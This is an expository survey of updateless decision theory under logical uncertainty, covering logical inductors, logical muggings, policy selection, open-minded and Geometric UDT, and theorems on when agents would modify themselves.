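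The mugging requires a price of 50 cents on an uncomputed digit, but that price doesn't last. As the market runs, some traders compute the digit, and the price moves to $1 or $0. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, says that inductors learn logical facts "behind the scenes" in this way. The agent never conditions on the result, so it has no conditioning step to undo later. Once a computation has finished, the inductor provides no reasonable account of what it would have believed if the result had been different.

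Benson-Tilsen asks for a prior he calls thin. It would represent the consequences of policies and be able to use the results of computations, but longer thought would not add logical facts to it. It may contain some logical facts from the start. The agent will then not pay in a mugging on those facts, and it will not conflict with an earlier, more ignorant self. This partly addresses Dai's worry about 1 + 1 = 2, since the agent need not pretend ignorance of something its prior always contained.

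Another idea is to treat the prices on one early day as the prior. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so it would still satisfy the criterion if every price on day 23 were set to zero. An agent that took its prior from that day would think the digit could be neither odd nor even. The theory's guarantees concern the long run, not any particular early day. They also don't cover conditional probabilities given a false statement, though Garrabrant and colleagues think an inductor's beliefs about a conjecture's falsehood are likely to be reasonable before a disproof is found.

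Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates a problem with having no prior to return to. An agent knows a secret bit and can take 5 points or 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided that a predictor that doesn't know the bit expects the agent to take 5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1. But an agent that learns from a logical inductor ends up taking 10 almost every time, because giving up points when the bit is 0 gains it nothing then. Garrabrant compares this to keeping secrets, since people who want to be able to hide what they know must sometimes act as though they have something to hide when they don't.

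### Why universal inductors do not help

Universal inductors were an attempt to supply the missing prior. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that sees no theorems and assigns probabilities to sequences of bits. Conditioning it on the theorems of arithmetic turns it into a logical inductor for arithmetic. Researchers hoped that an agent could keep the unconditioned version as its prior and treat theorems as observations.

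However, the inductor doesn't need the axioms of arithmetic to work out pi. A short program generates all of pi's digits, and an inductor favors sequences with short descriptions. A sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs has a longer description, so it gets much less weight. Once the inductor has seen enough early digits, it predicts the distant ones. The mugging requires uncertainty about what a known computation will produce, but the inductor's uncertainty is about which theory describes its world.

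*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), which grew out of a discussion with Demski, works through a case with a distant binary digit. Omega asks for $1 if the digit is 0. If the digit is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent that would have handed over the dollar. The agent uses the universal inductor in its limit, after conditioning on a long run of early digits, so it is nearly certain of the distant digit and the 50% uncertainty is gone. If the digit is 1, the agent adopts the policy of paying, since it expects never to have to pay, and if the digit is 0, it adopts the policy of refusing. A fully informed agent would behave the same way.

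Nesov's remedy for such agents was to have Omega overwrite the calculation of the digit. That is hard here because the inductor contains traders that compute pi by every efficient method, including ones that are encrypted or check themselves for tampering. If Omega edits only the obvious calculations, two inductors can receive different rewards merely because the arithmetic in one is better hidden. The post concludes that such muggings are unfair problems, which depend on controlling the predictor's computation and have little to do with caring about impossible worlds.

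### Policy selection

With an ordinary coin, the agent can fix a simple policy at the start and its later selves can follow it. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) points out that this is much harder with logical facts, because the later selves are smarter. The early agent can't list a response to every mathematical result it might obtain, so it has to hand control to a complicated program that it doesn't understand.

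Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes such a handover with a logical inductor. An agent that must act on day n uses the market's prices from a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the prices of day n as input and returns an action. The early beliefs therefore determine how the agent uses the later ones.

In the mugging, suppose that the market cannot compute the digit by day f(n) and prices "odd" at 50 cents. At that price, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent selects it. By day n the price of "odd" has fallen to almost nothing, but the agent pays anyway. For an ordinary bet, the early prices favor a policy that accepts only if "odd" has a high price on day n, so the agent uses the digit once the market has computed it. Policy selection therefore passes both parts of the test for any digit that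 the market cannot compute by day f(n).

If the market can compute the digit by day f(n), the agent refuses to pay when the digit is even. A slower-growing f lets the agent choose its policy before learning the digit in more cases, but the agent then relies on worse beliefs. Take n to be one million, and suppose the market needs 500 days to compute the digit. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent chooses its policy on day 1,000, when it already knows the digit. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, it chooses on about day 20 and doesn't know the digit, but the market may assign almost any probabilities that early. Because f keeps growing, the agent eventually chooses its policy using good beliefs, which is an advantage over a successor chosen after a fixed time, but this takes longer with a slower-growing f.

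Demski called the method "a dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on choosing f. One commenter suggested looking for muggings at the beginning and deciding at once how to respond, but the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognize a mugging. Another proposed adding more layers, with the beliefs of day f(f(n)) choosing how to use those of day f(n), and so on. Someone replied that layers might help in particular cases but wouldn't remove the trade-off, since the first layer still makes silly choices if it knows too little. They also argued that no general solution exists, because "too early" just means having updated on too little and "too late" on too much.

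### How many primality tests?

Demski's question in the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, about how many primality tests the agent should take into account, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a number near 10¹⁰⁰ is composite but not divisible by 2 or 3. Omega asks for $100 because the number is composite, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been prime. Yuan gives the standard first guess for the chance that a number N is prime, 1/ln N. Each small factor that the agent rules out raises that chance.

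| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Its size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| Its size, and that 2 does not divide it | 0.87% | −$12 |
| Its size, and that neither 2 nor 3 divides it | 1.30% | +$32 |
| A complete primality test | 0% | −$100 |

An agent that knows very little refuses to pay, one that knows slightly more pays, and one that knows everything refuses. Each agent's beliefs are reasonable given how much it has calculated, and choosing f means picking one of the rows.

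*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a partial rule, which is to update first on whatever Omega's imagined alternative leaves unchanged. In its example, Omega pays $2 if a bit is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0, and the agent can look at a second bit that matches the first 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. Paying only when the second bit is 1 is worth 62.5 cents, if the second bit would have been the same in Omega's alternative. Primality tests do not meet this condition, because a number that fails a divisibility test would have passed it if it had been prime.

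## Whether an agent should eventually act on what it has computed

Policy selection lets an agent temporarily ignore a digit it has computed, but the digit eventually enters the beliefs the agent uses to choose policies. A fully updateless agent would ignore the digit forever. Which approach is better depends partly on who benefits when an agent ignores what it knows.

### Who gains

In the problem Agent Simulates Predictor, a predictor puts $1,000 in an open box. It also puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can find out what the closed box holds by simulating the predictor. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes then gets it $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. The predictor cannot run the agent's whole program, but it can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves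 the closed box empty. An agent that ignored the simulation and took only the closed box would get $1,000,000.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls a case like this, where the agent itself collects the gain, "all-upside". He calls the mugging "mixed-upside" and suggests a separate mechanism for each type. An all-upside choice is good no matter how the prior weighs the possibilities, so a theory could offer firm guarantees for such choices and a compromise for muggings. Separate treatment is especially attractive in mathematics, where nobody knows the right prior.

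Slepnev's argument about successors counts against any such compromise, and he thought that studying theories without reflective consistency was a waste of time. Demski accepted that we might have to give up reflective consistency and look for another way to get whatever made it desirable.

### The same digit every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues against permanent updatelessness. In its example, a coin lands tails and the agent pays Omega $100. A week later Omega asks for another $100 on the same toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in each week in which the agent would have paid after tails. By the prior, every week's deal is still worth $4,950, so a UDT agent never stops paying. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a heads world it knows is not real. Demski then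 replaces the coin with a digit of pi, expecting readers who would still pay to feel uneasy.

The arithmetic is the same in week 100 as in week 1, so the example doesn't refute UDT. But it shows how much depends on the prior probability of one half, which no later evidence can change. A puzzle's author supplies that number, while a real agent has to learn what problem it faces. To do that, it needs a broad prior that gives some weight to many strange worlds.

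Demski's example of such a world is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having the policy of an ordinary updating agent. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a probability of one half, and the agent finds itself on Earth and meets Omega. If the lizards' reward exceeds $4,950, the best policy by the prior is to refuse Omega, so the agent refuses even though it can see that it isn't in Lizard World. If the probability is only one in a million, the reward must exceed about $4.95 billion to have the same effect. Caspian's second predictor worked similarly in 2009, but Demski draws a more general conclusion, that a UDT agent with a prior broad enough for learning probably won't learn.

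He therefore considers a condition called eventual learning. As in policy selection, the agent chooses on day t using its beliefs from day f(t), and f(t) must grow without limit. Suppose f(t) is half of t, and Omega brings the same digit every week from day 30, when the agent first computes it. The agent pays through day 58, when it still uses its beliefs from day 29, and refuses from day 65 on, because its beliefs from day 32 include the digit. If Omega instead brings a new digit each week, which the agent computes only when asked, the older beliefs never include it and the agent keeps paying. Demski wants the agent to behave this way in both cases, though he does not insist that rationality requires eventual learning.

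Those five payments are worth $24,750 according to the prior, and a hundred would be worth $495,000. An agent that foresaw the weekly visits on day 1 would want to bind itself to keep paying. Demski has an imaginary critic argue that any agent that updates has a motive to turn itself into one that doesn't. The critic adds that UDT sacrifices something in the agent's actual situation only when it has a good reason, and that eventual learning requires it to disregard good reasons.

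Demski first answers that he knows of no theorem showing that UDT agents would not modify themselves. An agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance, and if people can see that UDT has trouble learning, so can a rational agent. He also denies that a reason drawn from the prior is automatically a good one. Suppose people are building an AI to use their own prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates. Splitting the difference would be catastrophic if one of them is correct. They would want the AI to find out which is right and act on the answer. People are also unsure which prior they endorse, so Demski thinks they should not freeze their present one either.

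This is a good argument for updating on which prior is right. It applies to the digit only if the early 50% was a mistake about the right prior, rather than a fair gamble that came out badly. Demski thinks some condition separates the two kinds of case, but he is not sure what it is.

### Revising the prior

An earlier proposal, *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and SMK, 2023), permits revision only when the agent thinks of something new. Its example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her move. If she is sure to keep going, an ordinary opponent swerves. The possibility that an opponent might keep going no matter what occurs to her only when she sees one do so.

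A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan and crashes. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of the possibility of a reckless opponent, and follows the best policy under that prior. Suppose Alice gets 1 for winning, −1 for yielding and −10 for a crash, and let c be the probability she should have given to a reckless opponent. Never yielding has an expected value of 1 − 11c, and yielding to anyone who keeps going has an expected value of −1, so she should yield if c is above 2/11.

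An ordinary opponent can exploit this. It foresees that if it keeps going, Alice will think of reckless drivers and yield, so it keeps going as they would. Macé and his co-authors accept this loss because the policy is still best according to the prior Alice now thinks she should have had. They set logical uncertainty aside. A commenter asked whether the same problem arises there, since agents also think of new hypotheses by reasoning, and rivals can influence which ones they think of. One reply conceded that nobody knows how to assign logical priors, but said that every theory that needs them has this problem.

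LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* reference page, which Demski last edited in May 2026, uses the term more broadly, for any approach that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Garrabrant and a researcher who posts as Diffractor suggested to Demski that an agent could choose as if the possibilities were bargaining with each other, instead of giving them fixed weights. In a toy calculation in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches. This is the Nash solution, a standard bargaining rule, if both sides get nothing without an agreement.

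| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

UDT maximizes the average and pays all five times, while the bargainers agree on two. The bargainers' result fits the intuition that the first payment is reasonable and the hundredth is foolish. However, the agent in the tails branch gains nothing from any payment and has no reason to bargain, so Demski has to imagine that the mugging is part of a larger deal.

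Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea into a definite rule. He divides the prior into hypotheses and uses what an updating agent would do as the fallback. An agent following the rule chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback.

In Demski's example, an AI must learn whether people value rainbows or puppies. The two are equally likely. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI will soon find out, and UDT normally has it make whatever people turn out to value. But suppose that under each hypothesis, people also care about what the AI would have made if the other hypothesis were true. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors".

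| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Whichever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows even after the AI learns that people want puppies. Geometric UDT rules this out because utility under the puppy hypothesis would be 90 lower than with the fallback. One commenter thought UDT's answer was correct, since on these assumptions nobody cares which world they are in and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that this holds if the even odds represent what people value, but not if they represent uncertainty about which hypothesis correctly describes the true value.

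In the mugging, whether the agent pays under this rule depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If "odd" and "even" are separate hypotheses, paying leaves the "even" hypothesis $100 worse off than the fallback, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis gives each parity probability 1/2, paying gains it an expected $4,950, so the agent pays. Demski suggests weighting hypotheses by their probability to make the division matter less, but no weight turns the $100 loss into a gain. The old question of whether to count the impossible parity therefore becomes a question of how to divide the prior. Demski also admits that two hypotheses with exactly opposed values block every bargain, because whatever helps one harms the other.

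### Updating on calculations but not on observations

A simpler compromise is for the agent to be updateless about what it observes but update on everything it computes. A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) proposed this, arguing that it never discourages clear thinking. Such an agent does badly in logical muggings, but the commenter doubted that these are common and thought an agent that expected one could bind itself in advance. A later review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly favors keeping the prior about physics but learning about logic.

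*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) offers some support for acting on what the agent has computed. An agent might pay Omega after a coin flip because it cares about what happens in other possible worlds, but caring about impossible worlds seems to make no sense. It might also pay because it could be a simulation that Omega is running, though it is unclear whether anyone can simulate an impossible world. An agent can also commit in advance to paying, including on digits of pi, but only on those it has not yet computed when it commits. A commenter disagreed, suggesting that an agent that knows the digit is odd can still negotiate with a hypothetical agent that doesn't know. The hypothetical agent takes the "even" case seriously, which gives the first agent an indirect reason to do so too.

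Soto raised two objections to the compromise. First, calculation and observation are not sharply distinct. Someone who reads a digit off another person's computer has both observed a screen and learned some arithmetic. Second, commitment races in bargaining can produce equivalent situations even if Omega never comes. In Chicken, a driver who visibly commits to driving straight wins, because the other driver's best response is to swerve. So a driver who works out that the other will commit, and acts on that conclusion, swerves. This gives each driver a reason to commit before thinking much, and if both do, they crash.

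The commenter replied that this looked like a case where ignoring calculations leads to terrible decisions, and asked for one where it helps. Soto was short of time and didn't give one. Ignoring calculations would help in Agent Simulates Predictor, because a fact the agent calculated costs it a million dollars. The compromise therefore has a larger drawback than its defender allowed, and it is the agent itself that loses out.

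Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected to Soto's suggestion that updateless agents might fear information. Yudkowsky said an updateless agent can learn anything, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the hard part is deciding which information should affect which actions. The agent has to decide this using its prior, before it knows enough to decide well.

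### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows that how Omega predicts can determine which information the agent should use. In its example, Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads and can pay $100 if it lands tails. The coin is biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If p is the probability of heads given those tosses, paying is worthwhile when 100(1 − p) > 10p, or p < 10/11.

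After n practice tosses that all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nine heads in a row put it exactly at the threshold of 10/11, and ten put it above, at 11/12. Whether the agent should refuse to pay after ten heads depends on what Omega does if the next toss lands tails. In Version A, Omega checks whether the agent would have paid after the practice tosses it actually saw. In Version B, Omega awards the prize with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The table shows the average payoffs in dollars, over all possible outcomes with ten practice tosses, for always paying and for refusing only after ten heads.

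| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by refusing after ten heads | $0.83 | $0.83 |
| Prize money lost | $0.76 | $4.55 |
| Better policy after ten heads | Refuse | Pay |

The agent never changes its prior in either version, but in Version A it behaves as if it had, because its response to ten heads affects nothing that happens after other practice tosses. In Version B, a refusal after ten heads lowers its chance of a prize in every case. Demski and colleagues want an agent to act as if it had updated on its own calculations too, unless it has a good reason not to. This would limit the damage from a bad prior.

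### What the theorems prove

Demski and colleagues also give theorems about when a UDT agent has no wish to modify itself, which Demski had found lacking in 2024. The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it. The two are equally good by fairness, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

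The proof is short because one calculation settles everything, leaving the agent no later decision to trust or distrust. UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, is more realistic but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. It picks red if it thinks its other choice has less than a one-third chance of being green. Such an agent might want to become a UDT 1.1 agent, so the second theorem assumes that these coordination failures do not occur.

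In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure without knowing what it will choose. It knows that it follows UDT 1.0, and each self-modification can change its response to only one observation. The theorem also uses a finer version of fairness and a weaker assumption about coordination. Finally, the agent must expect its later choice to be as valuable as the best option available. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they consider the assumption rather strong.

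These results weaken Demski's earlier answer to his critic, since UDT's stability is no longer only a conjecture under these assumptions. But the theorems use the agent's own prior to evaluate every policy. The lizards reward behavior, so they satisfy the fairness condition, and a UDT 1.1 agent that refuses Omega because of them does not want to change. This stability is not evidence that the agent's prior was worth keeping.

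### Why they stop short of logical uncertainty

The theorems assume a prior and a list of possible observations. With a logical inductor, the natural prior is its early prices, whose poor quality was already an obstacle for policy selection.

The other obstacle is the size of the agent's list of beliefs. A policy specifies an action for each observation, but an agent that thinks for longer does not receive observations in the usual sense. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's full list of beliefs as the observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible list. UDT then requires a probability for each list. But at any moment an inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that states all of those prices is much longer than any of them, so the inductor has no price for it.

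Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction addresses the problem of size. It leaves the inductor's prices for short sentences almost unchanged, apart from rounding, and sets prices for long ones by two rules. First, if the agent supposes that tomorrow's price list will be Q, its probability for any statement becomes that statement's price in Q. Second, today's price must equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a digit can be priced at 50 cents today if the agent gives equal chances to lists that price it at 90 cents and at 10 cents. When tomorrow's list arrives, the change in price is an ordinary Bayesian update.

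This gives the inductor the conditioning step that Benson-Tilsen found missing, so an updateless agent has a definite update to ignore. But the rules also allow the agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, in which case it assigns probability zero to every change that actually occurs. The rules also don't determine what the agent should expect if it responds to a given list with a given action, which is the quantity UDT maximizes. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further constraints would fill the gap. One of these, from Soto, is that an agent should believe the instances of a general statement, even very long ones, as strongly as it believes the statement itself. Demski and colleagues have not proved a theorem for this setting, and the poor early prices remain a problem.

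### Dai's assessment and a later reply

Dai had doubts before most of this work appeared. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists the problems he had been trying to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. One is that commitment races extend into "logical time", the order in which agents work things out, and it is unclear how to make the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness work. He knew of no definitive solution to any of them and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

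Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) goes further and argues against making agents logically updateless. An agent that keeps its early mathematical beliefs may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics, and Wyeth would not build a robot that way. Wyeth prefers to start from evidential decision theory, which picks the action that would be the best news about the world. The agent uses everything it already knows, including mathematics, to decide what commitments to make from now on. It would pay in a mugging that depends on a digit it has not yet computed, if it anticipated the mugging, but would refuse if it already knew the digit.

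Wyeth concedes that such an agent could start rewriting itself as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and so repeat UDT's mistake. The danger may be smaller with mathematics, because the agent might have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself.
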